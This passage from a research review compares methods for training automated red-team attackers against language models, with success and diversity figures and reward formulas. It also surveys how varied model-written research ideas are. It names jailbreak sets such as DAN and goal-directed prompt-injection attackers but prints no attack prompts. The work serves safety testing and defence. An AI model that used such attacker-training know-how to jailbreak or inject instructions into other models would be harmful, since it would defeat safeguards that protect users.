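| Run | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Success after 12 | Success after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
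| Learning defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Halfway through training, the attacker facing a fixed defender had kept about half of its variety, while the attacker facing a learning defender had kept nearly 90%. By the end, the two differed little. Tava concludes that a learning defender delays the loss of variety but does not prevent it.

Even the delay may be smaller than the table suggests, because the table compares only one run of each kind. Three earlier runs also had a learning defender, and their ADR after 12 updates was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Averaging all four learning-defender runs reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.27. The two runs in the table had identical settings for the first two updates, since the defender had not yet learned anything, but their ADR already differed by 0.16. Both attackers had an unusually large update in that period, and the larger one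 was in the run with the fixed defender, so that attacker may have narrowed early by chance.

Halving the learning rate did not clearly help either. After 24 updates, the attacker trained at the lower rate kept more variety but was also less successful. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, its average ADR was 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the attacker trained at the full rate. These averages use only a few checkpoints, but they provide no evidence that slower training preserves more variety at the same level of success.

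Other studies report larger or more lasting benefits from joint training. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, one model learned to attack and defend in turn, and its attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender drifted towards a few themes. But in the joint training, both roles shared the same weights, so learning to defend also changed the attacker directly. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) reports that removing repeated rounds of joint training lowered an attacker's diversity score from 0.588 to 0.156, while removing a penalty for similar attacks lowered it only to 0.514.

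The results may disagree because the defenders differed in strength. Tava's defender took only about 12 small training steps per round, and more than half of the attacks against it still succeeded near the end. A defender that completely blocked the attacker's most common attack would remove that attack's advantage, so training would push the attacker much harder towards other attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against several different defenders at once, partly to stop it from specialising in one defender's weaknesses.

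Whether diversity appears to rise or fall also depends on the measure. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) found that diversity rose late in joint training, but it measured how far the attacks had moved from the initial seed attacks. An attacker that replaced all its seed attacks with a single new template would score well on that measure, even though its ADR would fall.

### What narrower attacks cost

Tava's attackers could reach more of the harmful goals after training, despite the narrowing. Before training, the three attackers succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 15%, 23% and 19% of the 26 goals. After 24 updates, all three succeeded on every goal. The narrower attackers would have been far more useful to a developer who only wanted to know whether the defender could be made to produce specific harmful answers.

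This was possible because Tava supplied the goals. An attacker that had to choose its own might have concentrated on a few easy ones, as the Gopher attacker did with its questions. With fixed goals, the attacker loses range in its methods, and the size of that loss differed considerably across the three runs. An automatic classification sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. At the last update of the first run, 79% belonged to one family, hypothetical framing. In the third run, the same family accounted for only 32%, and three others each had between 17% and 30%. Yet both runs ended with an ADR of 0.63. A red team could not have learned from an embedding score alone which attacker still used several kinds of method.

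A narrow range of attack methods may do more harm when the attacks are used as training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, jointly with their 14-billion-parameter attacker, then tested the defender on attacks from four public collections.

| Test set | Success against original defender | Success after joint training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
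| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

The defender improved least on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of jailbreaks shared online that looked different from the attacks it had trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks used in training may explain this. Their explanation is plausible, and the model can learn to resist most DAN attacks. Another joint-training method, AdvGame, reduced attack success on DAN to 10.3% with the same defender and a smaller attacker.

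But AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how varied its attacks were. In their own experiments, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the larger one improved the defender on all four sets, so the attacker's strength also matters. To isolate the effect of a narrow range of attacks, researchers would need to train the same defender against two attackers with equal success rates but different ranges of methods, then test both resulting defenders on attacks that neither had seen.

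## Research ideas and hypotheses: model output set against human work

Most research ideas take a long time to test, so researchers usually judge the variety of model-written ideas by comparing them with published papers or with ideas people wrote for the same task. The models' ideas are less varied in nearly all these comparisons, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

### New ideas from the same earlier papers

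Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They gave nine models much the same starting material that human researchers had used. They collected 11,683 papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and picked out about six earlier papers that had probably inspired it. The nine models saw only the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea with a motivation and a method.

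GPT-5.4-mini then labelled every idea on two axes with seven categories each. The first axis is the reason for the study, such as contradictory findings, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, or separate literatures to connect. The second is the kind of contribution, such as a formal proof, a new tool, systematic measurement, or a synthesis of existing approaches.

Connecting separate literatures motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. The next table gives each source's normalised entropy over the seven categories and its distance from the human distribution.

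| Source | Motivation: distance | Motivation: entropy | Method: distance | Method: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | – | 0.926 | – | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.348 | 0.758 | 0.227 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.351 | 0.737 | 0.211 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.382 | 0.658 | 0.368 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.417 | 0.640 | 0.364 | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.400 | 0.683 | 0.246 | 0.845 |
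| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.436 | 0.642 | 0.258 | 0.828 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.378 | 0.723 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.521 | 0.550 | 0.391 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.339 | 0.814 |

The distance is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. The sum is halved because every surplus in one category means an equal shortfall elsewhere. Gemini's 0.348 means that 34.8% of its ideas would need a different motivation label to match the human mix.

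Qwen3-8B gave connecting literatures as the motivation for 49.7% of its ideas, 37.6 percentage points above the human share. That gap accounts for almost all of the 38.2-point total distance between the model's motivations and those of human researchers, so the model gave no other motivation much more often than they did.

A user who told the model to stop connecting literatures would still get a narrow set of ideas. Without the ideas that connect literatures, the normalised entropy over the other six categories is 0.91 for the human papers, 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.65 for Qwen3-8B.

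In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model's motivations were less varied and further from the human mix. This matches Springer and colleagues' results for stories. Size had a mixed effect on methods.

Someone reading one idea at a time could easily miss the pattern. GPT-5.4-mini also rated each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a specific obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60, slightly above the human papers' 2.56, and contained less generic wording.

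Chen and colleagues then reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 2.35% of human ideas. Proposals to replace one part of an existing method made up 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models'.

The two models also tended to propose similar ideas from the same papers. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human idea, and 0.72 between Qwen's and the human idea. Asking a second model may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

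### Reasoning and longer context

Extended reasoning made the ideas narrower. Chen and colleagues ran two of the models with their "thinking" mode off and on.

| Model | Connecting literatures | Synthesis | Motivation: entropy | Motivation: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off | 49.7% | 38.7% | 0.658 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-8B, on | 71.1% | 52.2% | 0.481 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off | 52.2% | 22.5% | 0.683 | 0.400 |
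| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on | 59.1% | 30.7% | 0.620 | 0.470 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking makes a model rely more heavily on its preferred template. Because only one setting changed, this is better evidence than a comparison between different models, but it covers only two models. Their "base model" is the ordinary post-trained assistant with thinking turned off, so the table does not show the effect of post-training.

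The effect of reasoning on diversity seems to vary by task. Karouzos and colleagues found that forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately restored almost no variety on most of their tasks. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found no systematic relationship between a model's reasoning training and the diversity of its ideas.

More information about the earlier papers did not help either. In a test on 1,000 papers, the models read the full text of the earlier work and worked from their own summaries instead of the abstracts. Qwen3-8B's distance from human motivations rose from 0.376 to 0.430, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 0.368 to 0.400.

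### How much the set-up contributes

Some of the gap probably comes from how Chen and colleagues set the task. Their prompt described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", which encourages the habit they were measuring. They report that the preference persisted with other prompts. But the input also encourages combining existing ideas, because a model that sees six abstracts, and no failed experiments or unexplained data, has little else to work with.

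The human ideas had advantages too. They came from finished papers that had passed peer review, while each model idea was a first attempt. The prompt used to extract the human ideas also included a question about how each paper departed from earlier work, which may have made the papers look less like syntheses than they were.

The labels seem reasonably reliable. Two of the researchers checked 150 of them, and their average agreement with GPT-5.4-mini, corrected for chance, was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect. But they saw the model's labels before judging them, which tends to raise agreement. Labelling errors of this size can't explain a gap of 35 points or more, so the models' preference is probably real, though it might be smaller on a different task.

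### Agents that search the literature

A second large comparison found a much smaller gap. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 ideas from five models across 12 scientific fields. The models worked either from a simple prompt or within one of four agent frameworks that could search for more papers and revise their ideas. Within each research area, the mean pairwise embedding distance was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. Mathematics was the only field that did not follow this pattern.

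The two studies measure different things. Two proposals about different proteins may have distant embeddings even if both suggest combining existing methods, whereas Chen and colleagues' categories do not depend on the topic. Su and colleagues showed that mean pairwise distance is also a weak measure of variety, so the 7.5% could understate how often the agents used the same approach.

Telling an agent to be original did not reliably make its ideas more diverse. Agent Laboratory, one of the frameworks, tells its agents to write something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the papers it started with, but they were also the most alike, with a mean distance of 0.541 between them, compared with 0.546 for the simple prompt. The agents may all have moved away from the starting papers in similar directions.

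Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Tang and Yang also found that later human papers were further from the starting papers than the agents' ideas were. That comparison is less fair because a later paper had to cite only one of the five to count, so it could have been about something quite different.

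### Repeated ideas

Earlier work had shown how often a model repeats itself when it writes thousands of ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language research. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. After they removed ideas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another idea's, about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

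There is no comparable figure for humans. All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, and 4,000 human ideas on such narrow topics would also contain many repeats. The percentage also depends on the similarity threshold.

In the same study, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The two findings are compatible because the reviewers saw only a few top-ranked ideas, and a model can write a few ideas that look new even if it produces few distinct ideas overall.

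A model can also repeat ideas across users. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, used Claude Haiku to suggest one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. Only 22 of the ideas were distinct, because in each of two pairs, both researchers received nearly the same idea. Both pairs' ideas were about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis, so the repeats probably affected four of the eight researchers in medical AI.

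Two near-identical pairs are too few to give a reliable rate, and the pilot had no human comparison. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of users. If the same share of pairs were near-identical in a similar group of 240 researchers, there would be about 200 such pairs.

There is some evidence of narrowing across science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, while the collective range of topics studied became narrower.

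That study covers several eras of AI, including machine learning that predates modern language models, so it cannot show the effect of idea-writing assistants. It also points to a different cause, the concentration of AI-supported work in fields with plenty of data. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference in output may reflect who adopted it.

### The missing comparison with base models

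None of these comparisons isolates the effect of post-training. A published literature is the work of thousands of people with different knowledge, while a set of model ideas usually comes from one system. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that pretraining already merges many people's knowledge into one distribution, and that post-training narrows it further. If they are right, even a base model could produce less varied ideas than a human population.

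Their experiments with fitness products show how similar a model's first ideas from separate sessions can be. They sorted ideas into 28 categories along three dimensions: the fitness context, the psychological need and the form of the product. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those from ten separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 8.7.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure fell to 4.2. Each idea receives one category on each dimension, so ten identical ideas would score 3. The newer model therefore gave nearly the same first answer every time. The two models differ in many ways, so the result cannot be attributed to post-training alone.

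No published study seems to have run the direct test, which would give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same ideation task. The closest is *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on story writing and found that the tuned version was less diverse on every measure for every model.

Chen and colleagues' data would suit the missing test well. Researchers could give a base model the abstracts of the earlier papers as the opening of a document and have it continue with the abstract of a new one. They could then label its ideas in the same way as the others, after discarding any that make no sense.

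### Whether narrow ideas lead to worse results

A narrow set of ideas does no harm if it contains the good ones. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety in ideas affects the results of agents that design and train machine-learning models. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which an agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

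Researchers first analysed 11,000 attempts by agents built on six language models. For each agent, they calculated the entropy of the types of machine-learning model it planned to use in its first ideas, up to five. Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals.

The correlation is weak evidence of causation because the agents fell into two clusters. Those built on the stronger models averaged 3.5 different types in their first five ideas, and those on the weaker models averaged 2.8. The stronger models may simply be better at both producing varied approaches and writing code.

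To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the instructions of two agents built on DeepSeek-R1 from encouraging variety to asking for similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. On a subset of 22 competitions, the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other.

About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with altered instructions kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to get it working and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they could not implement an approach, and this benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers.

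The experiment shows that forcing an agent to repeat itself harms its performance, but not that an agent with ordinary instructions would gain from more variety. Changing the temperature did not affect the medal rate.

Other evidence on research agents is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, with the same language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better. When the researchers kept the agent fixed and changed the language model, variety was not decisive. The correlation between variety and results also differed by task, from 0.84 on one to −0.20 on another.

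Recent mathematics offers strong evidence that models with a narrow default range can still make discoveries. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

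This is consistent with the evidence of narrowness, because a default distribution describes what a model usually writes. An idea that appears once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 20, but a long enough search would probably find it. Lean can reject faulty formal proofs automatically, so a mathematical search can tolerate many failures. Most scientific hypotheses have no such checker, and a laboratory that can test only five ideas depends much more on which ideas the model writes first.

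### Prompts that widen a set of ideas

A better instruction is the remedy that needs the least extra computation. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had three models each write sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects. The standard prompt asked for a novel and suitable answer. Adding a request to stand out from other answers that might be generated for the same task raised the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. It used only about 10% more tokens.

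Their stronger method begins with one planning request, in which the model proposes five broad directions for the task. The model then writes 30 ideas in each direction, without seeing any of the others. Combining the plan with the request to stand out gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. Methods that generate a full set of ideas and then rewrite them also produced varied sets, but both rounds add to the cost.

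Ibrahim and colleagues did not test research ideas. In that use, the plan itself could lack variety, since a model that tends to connect literatures might propose five directions that all do so. A team could avoid this by assigning the directions itself, for instance from Chen and colleagues' list of seven motivations, but this would also need testing.

Personas are another way to vary the starting point. Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, then counted the different combinations of categories.

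| Source of ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 |
| GPT-4o, famous fitness innovators | 164 |
| GPT-4o, randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 |

The ordinary personas, such as a retired politician and an ink chemist, matched the human total. Deng and colleagues suggest that personas of famous innovators worked less well because texts often mention these people together, which leads the model to similar ideas. The advantage of ordinary personas was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

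A persona makes ideas more varied across sessions but more alike within one session. To counter this, Deng and colleagues asked the model to draft short titles, revise them to differ more from one another, and then write the full ideas. Combined with ordinary personas, this procedure produced more varied ideas than people did.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), another study of product ideas, reached a less favourable conclusion. It found that prompting made GPT-4o's ideas substantially more varied, but people working without AI still had the most varied ideas. The second-best approach was for a person to choose the problem and the model to propose a solution.

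The studies may disagree partly because they measured diversity differently. The less favourable study used embedding similarity, while Deng and colleagues counted categories. They found that an embedding measure made the standardised gap between people and the unprompted model two to three times as large, because people phrase similar ideas in different ways.

Both studies suggest that opening a new session for every idea is a poor strategy, because the model tends to start the same way each time. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, this approach sharply reduced variety.

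Prompts that borrow from human creativity training have had only partial success. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts, most of them adapted from methods such as brainstorming and design thinking, on five models. Simple prompts could make individual solutions more original, but solutions from different models remained similar.

### Several agents and several users

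Researchers have also tried to get more varied ideas by having several agents discuss them. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each increased the diversity of research ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), however, reports that the way agents interact makes their proposals converge. A team that wants variety would probably do better to have the agents write separately before they exchange ideas, though this order may not suit every task.

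For the problem of different users receiving the same idea, Xu and colleagues built a system called DivAlign. It writes a detailed profile of each researcher, generates several candidate directions for that person, and scores how well each one fits. It then chooses directions one at a time by maximising

A − λρ

where A is the fit between researcher and direction, ρ is the direction's similarity to the closest one already chosen for anyone else, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

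In a test with 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 with a simple prompt. It fell to 0.663 when the system chose the best-fitting candidate for each person, and to 0.608 with the penalty for repeats. The suggestions kept 99.9% of their fit score with the penalty. However, the penalty directly targets the similarity that the test measured. A language model also judged the fit, and the researchers might have rated the suggestions differently.

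### Training a model to vary its ideas

Other methods change the model itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained the assistant Qwen3-8B to answer each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earned a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passed a threshold set by the original model's answers to the same prompt. This prevented the model from earning the bonus with irrelevant text.

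When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different answers, up from 18 before training. On a group of tests that included scientific hypotheses, an embedding-based measure of variety rose by 155.5%. The training reward was also an embedding distance, so that figure may overstate the gain in distinct ideas. Average accuracy on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

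*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained the same assistant specifically to propose research. Its score for covering research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more categories out of seven. Its score for covering types of contribution rose only from 0.370 to 0.425.

Part of the method is to replace some of the model's actions with less familiar ones early in training. Without these swaps, paradigm coverage was 0.099 lower, so they account for about half of the gain in that measure. Coverage of contribution types was 0.067 lower, which would put it slightly below the untrained model's.

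More elaborate systems do not always improve novelty. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), an agent develops proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier papers. Its ideas scored higher for novelty than those from a single prompt. Compared with ideas from an earlier agent by Si and colleagues, they were more feasible but did not score significantly higher for novelty. Each proposal was scored individually, so a system could score well and still suggest much the same ideas to everyone.

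Training on experimental results has not solved the problem either. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) rewarded a model for ideas that worked when tested. To add variety, the researchers included different ideas from the previous round in the prompt, but they saw no significant early improvement and stopped the run.

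## Rewarding attackers for variety

Ordinary attack training rewards only success, so an obvious response to narrowing acquired in training is to reward variety as well. Each attempt is in effect an experiment, in which researchers start several attackers from the same model, train them on different objectives, and compare their attacks.

### A bonus for novelty

Hong and colleagues trained their attacker to maximise the average of

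R(y) − β·ln[π(x)/π_ref(x)] − λ_E·ln π(x) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x)

where x is the attack, y is the target's answer, R(y) is how toxic the answer is, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x. The first two terms are the usual reward and the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The third is an entropy bonus, which favours attacks that the attacker would rarely write. The last term adds two novelty rewards, one for sharing few word runs with all the attacks written so far in training, and one for having an embedding unlike theirs. Repeating an attack should therefore become less profitable.

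In one experiment, GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, had to extend the openings of film reviews so that a target model would continue them with toxic text. The novelty bonuses made the attacks much more varied in wording and meaning, and about as successful as those produced by plain reward training. Against two targets tuned to follow instructions, the bonuses increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helped the attacker find more successful attacks.

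Two simpler remedies did worse. Raising β kept the attacks varied but made them much less successful, because it held the attacker close to a model that was not good at attacking. Rewarding variety in the target's answers did not make the attacks varied, possibly because the attacker could reuse old attacks and still get a wide range of answers.

### Why averaged novelty fades

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the embedding bonus. The bonus depends on an attack's average similarity to the whole history, so the attacker can keep repeating one unusual attack and lose almost no reward. Suppose an attack has an average similarity of 0.1 to 10,000 earlier attacks. If the attacker then writes 100 copies of it, the average rises only to 0.109. With t attacks in the history, one more copy changes the reward by at most about 2/t, so the effect of each copy shrinks as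 training goes on.

The wording bonus does not have this flaw, because it compares each word run with whichever earlier attack matches it best. Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to embeddings by comparing each attack with only its k nearest neighbours in the history:

B(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(x, x′), summed over the k most similar past attacks x′

The score compares each attack with its k nearest neighbours, where k is 16. Once there are 16 copies of an attack, the next copy's nearest neighbours are all identical to it, so it receives the lowest possible score.

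### Success as a threshold

Zhao and colleagues also changed the reward for success. A judge's scores of 0.83 and 0.96 both indicate a harmful answer, but ordinary training keeps pushing the attacker towards the higher score. DiveR-CT sets a required average score and otherwise rewards variety. It maximises

novelty − λ·(required score − average score)

and adjusts the weight λ during training. The weight rises while the attacks fall short of the requirement and drops once they exceed it. A second threshold, with its own weight, keeps the attacks readable.

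The next table compares attackers with similar success rates, because variety usually falls as success rises. The diversity scores cover only successful attacks, and the Vendi scores are rescaled.

| Attacker | Success rate | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Novelty bonus | 86.8% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
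| Novelty bonus | 69.2% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Novelty bonus | 44.4% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT's advantage over the novelty bonus is only 5% to 13% in mean distance but 45% to 54% in the Vendi score. Most of the advantage seems to come from the threshold. A version with the threshold but the old average over the whole history had a Vendi score of 0.117 at the middle success level, close to the full method's 0.123 and well above the novelty bonus's 0.084. Its training rewarded almost exactly what the mean distance measures, and it had the highest mean distance of all, 0.411, but it did worse than the full method on the other measures.

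The threshold also seemed to make attackers less likely to exploit the quirks of a single classifier. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training, the plain-reward attacker's success rate fell sharply, while DiveR-CT's held up better. Most of these experiments used small GPT-2 models. Against larger Llama chat models, DiveR-CT's attacks were still the most varied, and the novelty-bonus attacker became much less successful because its fixed weights did not adapt to a harder target.

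### Varied goals before varied attacks

Beutel and colleagues treated what an attack tries to achieve separately from how it does so. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, or extracts them from an existing collection of harmful requests. A single attacker then trains on all the goals and makes several attempts at each. Its reward is a product:

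success × similarity to a sample attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt. Because every goal comes with a different sample attack, this term discourages the attacker from using the same text for every goal. The difference term applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker cannot make up for a very low score on one by doing well on the others.

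Two attacks with the same goal share a topic, so their embeddings could be similar even if their methods differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore find the directions in embedding space that the goals occupy and remove them from each attack's embedding. What remains should mainly reflect the attack's style or tactics.

The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The next table shows the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe answers.

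| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reward | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reward training removed more than 90% of the attacker's overall diversity, while the full method kept nearly 60% of it. However, the attacks mostly did not follow the attackers' goals. On the tests for those goals, the one-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time, and the other attackers with varied goals only 3%.

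The scoring rule probably caused this. It averaged the score from the goal's own test with the score from a general classifier for harmful text, so an attack that got the top classifier score but failed the goal's test still received half the reward. Multiplying the two scores would have reduced that attack's reward to zero.

The method worked much better for prompt injections, where success depended only on each goal's own test. The trained attackers achieved their assigned goals 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Overall diversity barely fell, from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21, while style diversity fell more, from 0.78 to between 0.50 and 0.62. Supplying goals thus kept the attacks' aims varied but only partly preserved the variety of their methods.

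### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. If one attack has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the first should appear twice as often, whereas an attacker that only maximises reward would eventually stop writing the second. Training minimises the trajectory-balance loss:

[ln Z + ln p(x) − ln R(x)]²

Here p(x) is the probability of the whole attack, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. The loss is zero for every text only when p(x) = R(x)/Z. Computing this sum directly is infeasible, so training estimates Z while updating the attacker's weights. The loss also works on stored attacks, so the attacker can keep learning from a rare success.

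In Yun and colleagues' version, R(x) is p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the judge's score. The ideal GFlowNet attacker is then identical to the optimum of ordinary training with a KL penalty and the same β. That optimum is no more varied for one method than for the other, so any advantage of the GFlowNet must come from getting closer to it. The factor p_ref(x) also carries over the reference model's tendencies, including any loss of diversity it inherited.

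Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the method's instability to the estimate of Z. If the estimate is far too low, the loss pushes up the probability of every attack in the batch, which reinforces whatever the attacker already writes. Their loss avoids the estimate by comparing two attacks:

(ln[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − ln[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

The loss for two attacks with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 is zero when the attacker is twice as likely to generate the first as the second. The normalizing constant Z cancels out, and the best possible attacker stays the same. Kwon and colleagues also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because small differences may be noise.

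They also changed the reward, dropping the factor p_ref(x) and using the judge's score directly, but setting the reward to zero if the least likely fragments of an attack were too improbable under the reference model. Some such filter is essential because the judge gave gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, and there are vastly more meaningless strings than sensible sentences. Without a filter, even a sampler that produced attacks exactly in proportion to their reward would write almost nothing but gibberish.

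The next table gives the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024, after grouping those with similar embeddings.

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| With the fluency filter | 67 | 108 |
| With the filter, skipping near-equal pairs | – | 121 |

In the main comparison, the full method found 134 distinct attacks with a 93% success rate, while the original GFlowNet found about 18 with a 94% success rate. The new loss helped, but replacing the reference probability with a filter helped far more. This is expected from the formula, because multiplying by p_ref(x) keeps an unusual attack rare even if it works well.

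### Retraining the target and resetting the attacker

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still settled on whatever was easiest. In their published examples for one target, all the GFlowNet attacks concerned privacy, although such attacks scored fairly well on embedding distance. Their method, Active Attacks, makes the easy attacks stop working:

1. Train an attacker on the target and save the prompts that succeed.
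2. Have the target write refusals to those prompts, then fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and delete its stored attacks.
4. Repeat, by default for five rounds, then train a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds.

Retraining the target lowers the reward for attacks already found. If an attack's score falls from 1 to 0, its weight in the GFlowNet formula shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Resetting the attacker matters because it would otherwise begin the next round strongly biased toward attacks that no longer work.

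Each attacker may still narrow, but the final collection combines the successes of several attackers that narrowed to different kinds of attacks. This could explain why Active Attacks does better than Tava's learning defender, which only delayed narrowing in an attacker that was never reset. Fine-tuning the target added 78 minutes, or 6%, to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

To measure variety, Yun and colleagues had a classifier assign each attack to one of 11 hazard categories. Their score is essentially the Gini-Simpson index over these categories. Active Attacks reached six of the 11 categories, while the published examples for each of three other reward-trained attackers fell into just one.

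The six categories may not all represent serious weaknesses. In one of the six examples, the classifier counted an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus as unsafe specialised advice. It is also unclear whether the target was safe in the other five categories or the attackers failed to find its weaknesses there.

### Attacking each other's defences

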